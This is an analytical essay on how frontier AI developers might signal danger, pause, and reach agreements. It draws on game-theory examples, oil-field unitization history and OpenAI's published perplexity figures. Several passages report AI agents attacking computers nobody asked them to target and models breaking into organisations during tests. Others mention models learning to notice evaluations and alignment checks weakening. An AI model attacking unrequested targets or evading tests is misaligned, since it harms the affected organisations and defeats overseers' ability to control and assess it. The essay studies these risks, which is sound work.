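The two kinds of leader may also lose different amounts by pausing. A leader whose model is too dangerous to sell gives up little by delaying its sale. The pause still works as a signal, because what matters to the rival is how much a leader with a safe system would have lost. The signal is weaker if a leader with a safe system would also lose little, for instance because it was waiting for a new data centre anyway. The rival must also be able to see the pause. An idle training run in a private data centre looks much like a busy one from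 outside, so a company can claim to have paused without giving anything up.

Warnings of danger are also hard to interpret because they are often claims of strength. The ability to break into well-defended computers makes a model dangerous, but customers and governments might pay for that ability. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, accused AI laboratories of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026). A rival close behind may also take such a warning as a reason to speed up.

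### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

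Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He doesn't propose to halt training. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

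He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would sacrifice neither the companies' commercial advantage nor the American lead. That is a good reason to support the plan, but it makes support a poor signal of danger, because even a leader with a perfectly safe system would welcome a slowdown that kept everyone in the same order.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made his proposal. It had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential $30 trillion market. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that Anthropic's earlier call to slow down, published in June,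 came days after the company had reportedly filed for a share sale at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

Postponing the sale would have been the kind of sacrifice the example requires, because it would have been expensive for a company with a safe system. But the sale doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic may have thought it needed the money to stay in the race if nobody else slowed down, and warning that its industry could cause a catastrophe is not an obvious way to attract shareholders.

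The essay won support quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, and Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also backed it. Altman's agreement carries some weight because OpenAI has secret results of its own. But two leaders might both favor a slowdown that also bound the companies behind them. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with much larger ones, called the proposed arrangement a cartel. Companies further behind also have reasons to agree, since they gain if the leaders slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development.

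The critics' positions also match their interests. Nvidia sells more chips in a fast race, and Cohere could lose from rules that its bigger competitors helped to write. The venture capitalist David Sacks argued that nothing prevented the companies from slowing down by themselves, so they had no need to demand regulation first. His argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In the terms of the example, he was asking the companies to make their signal credible by giving something up.

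*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's earlier answer that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front without starting a wider discussion. If that is right, a leader with a truly dangerous system would not pause alone either. Government reactions suggest that Anthropic was not too pessimistic. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. A rival can draw the same inference from any leader's call to slow down.

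Companies also face a legal obstacle, because agreeing among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei wants government help with this. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal for developers to stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, identified the same problem. But Altman said that companies don't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin, which weakens the excuse for delaying at least part of the plan.

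Supporters of the plan could also lose more than Amodei admits. If only companies in democracies slowed down, and by enough to gain a year or two, American companies could lose their whole lead of about seven months over Chinese ones, though they might lose less because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. An American company that accepts this risk is giving something up, so its support for the second step is a little more believable than it would be if Amodei were right that the plan requires no sacrifice.

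Readers can learn little reliably from the essay about what Anthropic privately knows, but its case for slowing down does not depend on private knowledge. OpenAI and outside investigators have published reports on the Hugging Face attack, and rivals can use those to judge whether a more capable swarm would be a serious threat. They need to trust Amodei only where he relies on results from inside Anthropic, such as those on how fast AI is improving its own successors.

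### What the pauses cost

By the time of the essay, both leading companies had stopped some work. OpenAI had paused training on its latest models for just over two weeks before launching GPT-6 Astra, and it had held back its largest planned training run. The Indian Express described that run as still on hold in mid-September, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

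These pauses are some evidence that the companies were worried about controlling their systems. A company confident in its controls would have lost time without any benefit, unless it needed to reassure customers or politicians. OpenAI plainly needed to reassure them after the Hugging Face attack, so its pause could have been worthwhile even if its engineers thought the problem was minor. Anthropic had the same motive, since it had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests.

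The summer pauses were small signals to rivals. Two weeks is about an eighth of the four months by which open models trail closed ones, and OpenAI's pause ended in a launch. Neither company made its pause conditional on others stopping too. OpenAI went further in late September, announcing that it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. A pause with no end date and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra were both potentially much more expensive, and a company with a safe system would be much less likely to choose either. But outsiders mostly had to take OpenAI's word for what it had stopped.

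By December, Amodei was making a stronger claim. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a follow-up in which he claims that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead. If so, Anthropic has done at least part of what the sceptics asked. But to measure the sacrifice, a rival would have to know what Anthropic could have sold and how far ahead it would have been, and only Anthropic is in a position to know that. A rival can also see a cancelled launch more easily than one the company never announced.

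### What the leader intends to do

Even if an expensive pause convinces a rival that the leader's system is dangerous, the rival still doesn't know what the leader will do once it has made the system safe. A government may fear an American company's AI more if it is controllable, because the United States could then use it deliberately.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could try to prove its good intentions by making a large sacrifice now, as in the danger example. They conclude that this works badly, because an aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does.

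To see why, suppose being trusted is worth 20 to a restrained leader because its adversaries will not attack it. An aggressive leader gains the same 20, plus another 40 from exploiting its advantage over them later. A sacrifice of 25 would deter the restrained leader but not the aggressive one, and the aggressive leader will make any sacrifice that the restrained one will. Here the impostor can sacrifice more than the honest leader to be believed, whereas in the danger example the honest leader could sacrifice more because it had more to gain.

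A penalty that falls only on a leader that breaks its word is more promising. With these numbers, any penalty above 40 would make even the aggressive leader prefer to keep its word, without affecting the restrained leader. Governments already use a weak version of this when they make commitments publicly, since breaking them can be embarrassing. But American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the voters benefit. Other countries could punish the United States only if they still had some power over it, and an overwhelming advantage in AI might remove that power.

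Patell and Guest suggest putting valuable assets in escrow, which the United States would forfeit if it broke its promise. This does not rely on voters or future goodwill. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from aggression, and if AI makes the United States enormously richer, a sum that looks huge today may later matter little to it.

Intentions can also change. Elections and appointments bring in new people, and people who gain great power may come to want different things from it. The leader may be sincere and still not know what its successors will do. Because this uncertainty is shared, disclosure can't resolve it. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help a little, because it gives adversaries fresh evidence as a government's aims change, but they give little weight to private assurances, which a government can offer whether or not it means them.

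A more ambitious approach is to make aggression impossible, for example by building AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities or refuse to use them against other states. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The limits would also have to cover any weapons or more powerful AI systems that these systems helped to create. Adversaries would then have to verify that the systems they knew about had these limits, and that the United States had no highly capable secret ones. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. Reassuring an adversary would be even harder if it had read news reports that American companies already use powerful models they haven't released.

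## Agreements made before the results are in

Once a leader has seen its results, it has to convince its rivals that it is reporting those results truthfully. The parties can avoid that problem by signing an agreement before anyone runs the experiment. In the bargaining example, both sides would then accept any share for the leader from 46 to 66. If they agree on the midpoint, 56, and keep to it, there is no race, whatever the experiment later shows.

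Waiting for the results before making an agreement leaves the two sides worse off on average, even if they don't mind risk. When only the leader has seen the result and one side makes a final offer, the chance of a race is about 27% or 40%, depending on who makes the offer. A race wastes 20 out of a prize of 100, so by waiting the two sides together lose between 5.3 and 8 on average.

### How news destroys insurance

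Signing early would help even if everyone were going to see the result at once. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer explained that news can do harm by arriving before people have shared a risk. Suppose a river will flood one of two farms next year, and neither farmer knows which. They might agree to split their combined harvest. But once a reliable forecast shows which farm will flood, the other farmer has no reason to sign. The forecast doesn't reduce the total harvest, but it prevents the farmers from insuring each other.

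In the example, suppose the two sides wait for public news and then settle at the midpoint of the new bargaining range. The leader gets 80 if it is strong and 40 if it is weak. With a 40% chance of being strong, it gets 56 on average, the same as under the early agreement. But now let each side value a share at its square root, so that every extra unit matters a little less than the one before. To the leader, the gamble is worth as much as a certain share of

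(0.40 × √80 + 0.60 × √40)² ≈ 54.4.

The rival would get 20 or 60, for an average of 44, but it values that gamble at only about 41.4. Both sides would therefore prefer any fixed share for the leader between 54.4 and 58.6 to waiting for the results.

The gain is modest here because the loser still gets something. If the leader instead had a 0.56 probability of getting 100 and otherwise got nothing, the gamble would be worth only about 31 to the leader. So if the parties dislike risk, insurance is most valuable in the winner-takes-all race that people fear from AI.

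The size of the prize is also uncertain, and under an early agreement someone has to bear that risk. Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, ran laboratory negotiations in which one player received a fixed payment and the other kept whatever was left of an uncertain total. The players who bore the risk obtained a premium for it, which grew with their exposure. Sometimes the premium was so large that they did better than they would have without the risk. A rival that asks the leader for a guaranteed sum may therefore have to give up a lot in return, and might do better with a percentage.

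### Oil companies that share a reservoir

American oil companies have long faced a similar choice about when to sign. An oil reservoir often lies beneath land with many owners, who lease their drilling rights to different companies. Under the *rule of capture*, oil legally belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil flows underground towards wells, so each company has a reason to drain its neighbours' oil before they drain its own.

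This race wastes both oil and money. Fast extraction lowers the underground pressure that pushes oil upwards, which leaves some of it trapped. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) cites an official estimate from the 1920s that competing companies recovered only 20–25% of the oil, when 85–90% was possible with controlled extraction. On the Hendrick field in Texas, companies drilled one $57,000 well for every ten acres, although one for every 80 acres would have drained the field rapidly.

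The most complete remedy is *unitization*. The companies appoint one of them to run the whole field, and they all split the net revenue in agreed shares. The operator has no reason to race, because it can't gain by moving oil from one lease to another. Yet by 1947 companies had fully unitized only 12 of about 3,000 American fields.

Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, traced most of these failures to differences in what companies knew about the value of their leases. A companion article by Libecap and Wiggins (1985), *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, explains that disputes arose because a well provides information only about the rock close to it. Each company therefore knew most about its own part of the field, and engineers had to guess what lay between the wells. On the Prentice field in west Texas, companies' estimates of porosity (the share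 of the rock that is empty space able to hold oil) differed by 60–100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years.

Some of the evidence was also in company records. A lease might have produced little because the company had managed it cautiously, but the other companies couldn't easily verify that and knew that the owner wanted a larger share. A company whose lease was better than the public data suggested often did best to stay out of the agreement until production showed the lease's value. The most productive leases were the hardest to value, and their owners were the most likely to hold out. A strong AI leader is in much the same position when its rival will offer only the terms that suit an average leader.

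### Before drilling, during it, and late in a field's life

According to Libecap and Wiggins, agreement is easiest before anyone drills. At that point the leases look alike, so oil companies can divide the proceeds by acreage, and nobody knows whom the formula will favour. Drilling gives each company private information, which leads to disputes. Late in a field's life, the companies' estimates of lease values converge and agreement becomes likely again, but by then much of the waste has already happened.

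The law on when companies could sign unit agreements differed across three states. Wyoming consists largely of federal land, where the government encouraged companies to form units during exploration. Oklahoma and Texas allowed units only on developed fields. The table shows the percentage of each state's oil that came from fields unitized as a whole.

| State | Earliest stage for a unit | Consent needed | 1948 | 1960 | 1975 |
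|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (federal land) | Exploration | A majority | 58% | 64% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | Developed field | 63% of operators, by acreage, from 1951 | 9% | 24% | 38% |
| Texas | Developed field | Everyone | 0% | 7% | 20% |

After adjusting for field size and depletion, Libecap and Wiggins estimate that federal policy raised Wyoming's percentage in 1975 by 59 points compared with Texas. That effect seems too large to attribute to timing alone. The federal government owned the land and earned royalties from it, so it had a direct interest in preventing waste. It leased larger areas, which left fewer small companies to hold out, and it rewarded companies for forming units by extending their leases and exempting them from a limit on acreage. In Texas, antitrust law effectively prohibited unitization until 1949, so we can't infer anything about private information from the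 zero for 1948.

A comparison within federal land is more convincing. Companies that had developed federal fields before trying to unitize them could get the same exemption from the acreage limit, but their negotiations still dragged on and often broke down, like those in Texas and Oklahoma. Only the exploratory units went smoothly. Companies discovered Salt Creek, the largest field in Wyoming, in 1917 and didn't unitize it until 1939, but it is a less clear example because Congress added the unitization policy only in 1930.

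The evidence for late agreement is weaker. In Texas, a rise of ten percentage points in the proportion of the state's known oil already extracted came with a rise of about six points in the unitized share of production. But both figures tended to rise over those 28 years, and another factor, such as growing experience with unitization, could account for part of the connection.

Companies that failed to unitize a whole field often still unitized part of it. In 1971, fully unitized fields supplied 14% of Texan oil, and the 15 largest partial units supplied another 26%. Weaver (1986) likewise finds that Texas achieved substantial unitization without a law to compel holdouts. But partial units were a poor substitute for full ones. On the Slaughter field, companies formed 28 separate units and spent about $156 million on injection wells just to keep oil from crossing the boundaries. A pact among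 some AI developers might similarly reduce the waste of racing but leave its members spending heavily to guard against developers outside it.

Private information cannot explain every failure to agree. Smith and Libecap (2001) argue in *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* that voluntary unitization may be unable to prevent waste in fields that contain different kinds of substances, such as oil and gas. Similarly, a company that mainly wants revenue and a government that mainly wants military security may disagree about how to run a joint AI project even when they have the same information.

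### Quotas were easier to sign and easier to break

When companies couldn't agree on permanent shares, many tried output quotas, which left each company with its own wells and adjusted as production changed. In their study of five large fields between 1926 and 1935, Libecap and Wiggins found that success depended heavily on the number of companies and how unequal they were. On the Yates field, the six companies at work reached a private agreement two months after the field's discovery and complied fully. East Texas had 147 companies a few months after its discovery, and limits worked there only while the army occupied the field in 1931 and under federal controls in 1933.

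Frontier AI looks more like the Yates oil field than the East Texas one in that a few companies are far ahead of the others. But 14 more companies entered Yates within a year, and open-weight developers could similarly increase the number of parties an AI agreement would need.

The form of the quotas mattered too. Small companies often insisted on quotas per well, then drilled more wells to increase their allowance. A limit on the computing power used for any one AI system could have the same weakness, since developers might use what they saved to run more experiments or more copies of an existing system.

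### Bargaining in the laboratory

Oil fields differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, so Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio (1991), in *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, ran a laboratory experiment modelled on oil-field bargaining. Their results support the view that imperfect information undermines unitization and affects the shares people agree on. Because a laboratory excludes royalties and political lobbying, the results are useful support for the private-information explanation, though the subjects were not executives with billions of dollars at stake.

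*Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied people bargaining over several issues at once and found that showing them more about each other's values and costs did not raise efficiency. With more information, they agreed more often when there was little to gain, but when there was much to gain they took more risks and clashed over what was fair. Letting them make offers on combinations of issues helped far more. Negotiators over AI might therefore do better to treat pace, revenue and access to the technology as one package. Since the gains from an AI agreement could be very large, a leader that reveals everything might start a quarrel over fairness.

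### Where AI differs from oil

Before drilling, acreage is an obvious formula for dividing shares because one acre looks much like another. AI developers have no formula as obvious, because they already differ in computing power, staff and existing models. They could still agree early. In the example, the leader is ahead from the start and gets more than half, and the two sides only need to agree on its average chance of winning. But they would have to negotiate that number, and each side would argue for the measure that favored it.

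A second difference is that an oil company with a good well still has to share a finite field, while an AI developer can use a good model to build a better one. Companies can also count barrels, and courts will enforce a contract to divide them. Nobody has a comparable unit for AI capability, and no court could compel a superpower to share.

Large oil companies had a further reason to sign. They held leases all over a field, so they could expect gains on some leases to offset losses on others. Small companies with one very productive lease had no other leases to offset a loss, so they resisted. An AI company that expects a single winner is in the same position as those small companies, however large its revenue, because it has no second race in which to recover its losses.

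Governments may also be unable to impose what the parties can't agree on. The companies that blocked private agreements in Texas also fought the laws that would have overridden their refusal, and small producers defeated attempts to compel unitization for 26 years after 1949. Oklahoma passed a law in 1945, but it exempted fields discovered more than 20 years earlier and left out new fields until companies had fully developed them. AI developers with a promising secret would have the same reason to demand exemptions for work already under way. A legislature that wanted to act first would have to do so before it knew who those developers were.

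### When it is better to wait

Economists have studied the timing of agreements most directly for climate treaties. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Na and Shin, 1998) compares three countries negotiating before and after they learn how climate policy will affect each of them. Negotiating before works better, because countries with the same expectations can all accept the same treaty. Suppose a joint project costs each country 3, and each expects a benefit of 4. All three will sign. If they first learn that their benefits will be 1, 4 and 7, the country that would receive 1 will refuse.

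In *Learning and International Environmental Agreements*, Kolstad and Ulph (2008) compare countries that learn about the damage before joining a treaty, after joining, or not at all. They find that learning generally reduces the welfare a treaty can achieve.

Other assumptions reverse the ranking. In the three-country case, the project still produces 12 at a cost of 9, so the country that gains 7 can keep the treaty alive by paying 2 to the country that gains 1. The payment works because everyone has seen the news. If each country's benefit were private, every country could claim to be the one that gains 1. These models mostly compare shared ignorance with shared news, so they understate the risk of waiting for news that only the leader will see.

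News also has value if it changes what the parties should do. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the next AI system will be dangerous. A limit on development would benefit each party by 30 if the system is dangerous and harm each by 10 if it isn't. Signing an unconditional limit now is worth 0.30 × 30 − 0.70 × 10 = 2 to each party. Waiting for public news, and then adopting the limit only if the system is dangerous, is worth 0.30 × 30 = 9, minus the harm from racing in the meantime. Waiting is better if that harm is below 7.

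The parties can do even better by signing an agreement now that imposes the limit only if a test shows danger. They get the full 9 without racing while they wait. The federal oil units worked this way. Companies agreed on the rules before drilling, but a lease earned a share only after drilling proved that its area held commercial amounts of oil, a result that others could check. If the operator neglected a lease, its owner could drill there, demand inclusion after finding recoverable oil, and recover a multiple of the cost. An AI agreement would need a test that the rival trusted and that the leader couldn't quietly skip.

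### What it costs to hold the leader to its promise

The main objection to early agreements is that the leader may not keep them. Suppose the leader agrees to accept 56 and then learns that it is strong. Racing is now worth 70 to it, so it gains 14 by leaving the agreement. Unless the penalty for leaving is at least that large, it will leave, and the agreement will restrain only a weak leader.

The penalty can be smaller if the leader gets a larger share. At 66, a strong leader gains only 4 by leaving. But the rival may be tempted as well. If it discovers that the leader is weak, racing is worth 50 to the rival, compared with the 44 it gets when the leader's share is 56 and the 34 it gets when the leader's share is 66. For any leader's share *x* from 50 to 70, the two temptations are

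(70 − *x*) + (*x* − 50) = 20.

Changing the share only moves the temptation to leave from one side to the other. But the rival can't act on the result while it stays secret. Secrecy makes a late agreement harder to reach, but it makes an early one easier to keep because only the leader learns when to leave.

A leader might also cheat without leaving the agreement, by accepting its 56 and continuing to build in secret. If cheating brings the same gain of 14 and the rival would catch it only half the time, the penalty has to be 28 to deter it. For a prize worth $1 trillion, a penalty of 14 means $140 billion, and 28 means $280 billion. A company could perhaps pledge some of its shares, but a dominant state could refuse to pay.

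Unitization reduces this problem by making it physically difficult to leave. The operator plugs some wells, uses others for injection and changes the flow of oil through the field. After that, Libecap and Wiggins explain, nobody can tell which lease the oil came from, and a company can't simply go back to its old business. Quotas left the wells in place, and on three of the five fields the agreements soon broke down. A common limit on AI development resembles a quota because every developer keeps its own chips and staff. A joint project that merged them would be harder to leave, so companies would be much slower to join.

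*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit now to give away part of any future profits that amount to a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The expected cost of signing is low because any one company is unlikely to make such profits. If a company sees a 1% chance of a $1 trillion windfall, promising a fifth of it has an expected cost of $2 billion. If the windfall arrives, keeping the promise costs $200 billion, a hundred times the expected cost at signing. The company then has a much stronger reason to break the promise, and more money to hire formidable lawyers.

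Still, such a promise could help in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the winner of the race has to give the loser 10 of the 100. Winning then matters less, and so does the leader's secret. A strong leader would accept 64 instead of 70, and a rival that knew only the average would concede up to 64.8, so a common share exists again. In general, if the winner gives up a fraction *t* of the prize to the loser, the condition for a common share becomes

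(*p*ₛ − *m*)(1 − 2*t*) ≤ *a* + *b*.

In the example, *t* has to be at least one-twelfth, or about 8%. The parties don't have to agree on the pace of development to get this benefit, and they can make the promise without knowing who is ahead. But the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit humanity broadly, so a particular rival might receive much less than 8%. And a rival that could make a single final offer would still prefer to gamble on the leader being weak.

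### Whether the next generation offers another chance

By late 2026 it was too late for an early agreement about the models that existed then, because the leading companies already had unreleased ones. If oil is a guide, they were negotiating at the worst stage, when each party had learned something but the results were not yet obvious to everyone. A common reply is that each new generation of models brings new shared uncertainty. OpenAI says it does not know what its next models will do. Oil companies that were deadlocked over an old field could still form a unit on unexplored land, and AI developers might likewise sign an agreement that covers only future models.

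How well this works depends on how much a success today reveals about the next attempt. Suppose the two sides bargain over the next generation, with the same numbers as before. Nobody has run the new experiment, but only the leader knows whether its last one succeeded. Let *h* be the chance that a leader whose last experiment succeeded will succeed again. Racing would be worth 30 + 40*h* to that leader, and the rival, which knows only the average, will still concede up to 66.

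If *h* is 40%, the two sides learn nothing from the last result and share the same uncertainty again. Up to 60%, the rival still prefers an offer that every leader would accept, and there is no race. Between 60% and 90%, a common share exists, but a rival that makes the offer does better by betting that the leader is weak. Above 90%, no common share exists. A new agreement is therefore possible even if uncertainty returns only partly.

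In oil, what a company learned from drilling one tract did help it value the next. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) examined government auctions of offshore tracts next to known deposits. Nobody had drilled the tracts for sale, but companies with wells on neighbouring tracts had a much better idea of what was under them. Those companies made good profits on the tracts they won, while other bidders roughly broke even.

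AI developers probably carry over even more, because they use one model to help build the next and keep the methods that worked. But even the builder of a leading model can misjudge the next one, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If AI systems take over more of the research, *h* will probably rise, and each generation will offer a worse chance of agreement than the last.

The parties would also have to be quick. Federal oil units usually took up to six months to form, even though they had an established legal procedure and involved no foreign governments. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. A full generation may take longer, but negotiators would be wise to aim for a standing rule that covers several generations.

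Finally, a rival has to consider why the leader wants to sign. A leader that has secretly run the experiment and failed would gladly accept 56, because racing is worth only 30 to it, while one that has secretly succeeded would refuse. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader has already run the experiment, the leader's acceptance lowers the probability that it is strong from 40% to 25%, just as six months of silence did. A settlement at 56 is still possible. The rival should refuse to sign only if it thinks the chance that the leader has run the experiment is above about 74%.

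## When the leader publishes its own results

A leader that can prove its strength doesn't need its rival's trust. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that people with private information of this kind will disclose it voluntarily if it is easy to prove. Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*. They were writing about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods, but the reasoning also applies to AI developers.

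Suppose a leader's chance of winning the race is equally likely to be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and the leader knows which and can prove it for free. If every leader kept quiet, the rival would assume the average, 0.6, so leaders at 0.7 and 0.8 would do better by proving their strength. Once they do, the rival assumes that a silent leader's chance is 0.5 on average, so a leader at 0.6 proves its strength too. That lowers the average for silent leaders to 0.45, which gives a leader at 0.5 a reason to do the same. Only a leader at 0.4 then stays quiet, so the rival can infer its chance from its silence.

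If AI worked like this, private information would hardly matter to a settlement, because it would disappear once the parties started negotiating. But the argument assumes that the leader can withhold its evidence and can't fake it, and that the rival knows the evidence exists. A rival that isn't sure whether the leader has run its experiment can't tell a bad result from no result. The argument also assumes that disclosure itself does the leader no harm and that the leader always gains by looking stronger, but neither is true in the bargaining example.

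### What a strong leader gains from proof

Racing is worth 70 to a strong leader, and a rival that knows the leader is strong would concede up to 90. Who gets the 20 in between depends on who makes the next offer.

If the rival makes it, the rival offers 70. The leader could have had 70 by racing, so it gains nothing by proving its strength. The rival collects everything that the two sides save by not racing. If they split the difference, the leader gets 80 and gains 10. If the leader makes the offer, it gets 90 and gains 20. (Even that overstates the value of proof a little. A strong leader that demanded 90 without any proof would get it one time in three and average about 77, so proof adds only 13.)

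The evidence that proves a leader's strength may also help its rivals catch up, so the leader benefits from disclosure only if the harm is smaller than this gain. Suppose that publishing its results lowers a strong leader's chance of winning from 0.80 to 0.75. Racing is now worth 65 to the leader, and the rival will concede at most 85. Splitting the difference gives the leader 75, which halves its gain from disclosure. If the rival makes the offer, the leader gets 65 and would have done better to say nothing. Once strong leaders have a reason to keep quiet, silence is no longer a sign of weakness, and the chain of disclosures never starts.

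The rival could solve this by promising 75 to any leader that shows it is strong and offering 30 to any that doesn't. A strong leader then gains 5, minus whatever it loses by disclosing. The rival averages 0.40 × 25 + 0.60 × 70 = 52, compared with 46 when it guesses. But it has to commit to the 75 before it sees the proof, because afterwards it has no reason to offer more than 70.

A real developer also has several audiences. It may want investors and recruits to think it is strong, but regulators and foreign governments to think it is harmless. Even the rival may respond to proof of the developer's strength by racing harder, as in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

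### The figures OpenAI published

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures for models from GPT-3.5 onwards, the kind of data that developers usually guard as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented them in an essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wrote that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that OpenAI thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them.

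A language model reads text as a series of tokens and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity on a test text of *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *P*(token *i* | all earlier tokens),

where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. OpenAI's test text is a fixed sample of its own code, held back from training.

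The scores are easier to read as probabilities. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, *e*⁻ᴸ is the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
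| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

The score rose only from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that settles questions mathematicians have worked on for years. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expects further "transformative capabilities" in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to work less well in that range, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them.

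This is unusually direct evidence for the first premise, that developers learn things by building that they could not learn by argument. The chief scientist of a leading developer can say roughly what score a future model will have but not what that model will do. His competitors share his uncertainty about the range, so an agreement about it would be the kind of early agreement that oil companies found easiest to sign.

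Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS notes that he set no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites Reuters' observation that the proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would verify it. Negotiators would be most likely to disagree about these missing terms.

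### How much rivals learned from them

The speed of recent progress was probably the most useful information for a rival. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

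OpenAI also included an unreleased model from November, which scored 0.732, compared with 0.761 for its best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra. If the score kept falling at the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 after about four. Those dates are uncertain because they are based on only a few months of data, but a rival that had expected the next large advance in 2028 would have good reason to reconsider.

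gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that public information largely explains the sudden fall. OpenAI was widely known to have failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described the model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to have proved it. It fits OpenAI's account, which attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation. Pachocki adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

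The acceleration may also be partly due to how it was measured. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, doubts the measurement, and OpenAI admits its sample of test data is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve, but worries that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided text into tokens differently from later models and that OpenAI may not have corrected for it. Neither problem would easily account for the fall during 2026, long after the change in tokenization.

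The figures show rivals that better pretraining is possible, which might persuade them to put more money into it, but they don't show how OpenAI achieved it. Publishing them therefore put OpenAI at some disadvantage, though probably less than revealing its methods would have. thezvi thanks OpenAI for accepting "a real cost", but Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, argues that the figures can't be very sensitive commercially, since OpenAI released them. If Calvin is right, publishing them was a weaker sign of good faith than OpenAI's supporters believe.

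### Microsoft's figure and the problem of comparison

Almost immediately afterward, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

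Comparing models by log-perplexity, their average loss per token, is misleading if they use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20, the models' log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Suleyman suggests dividing by the length of the text in bytes instead, which removes this difference. But the companies would still need the same test data, and he calls Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test data a special case. OpenAI is unlikely to give its code to Anthropic, and a test text is no longer useful once a competitor has trained on it.

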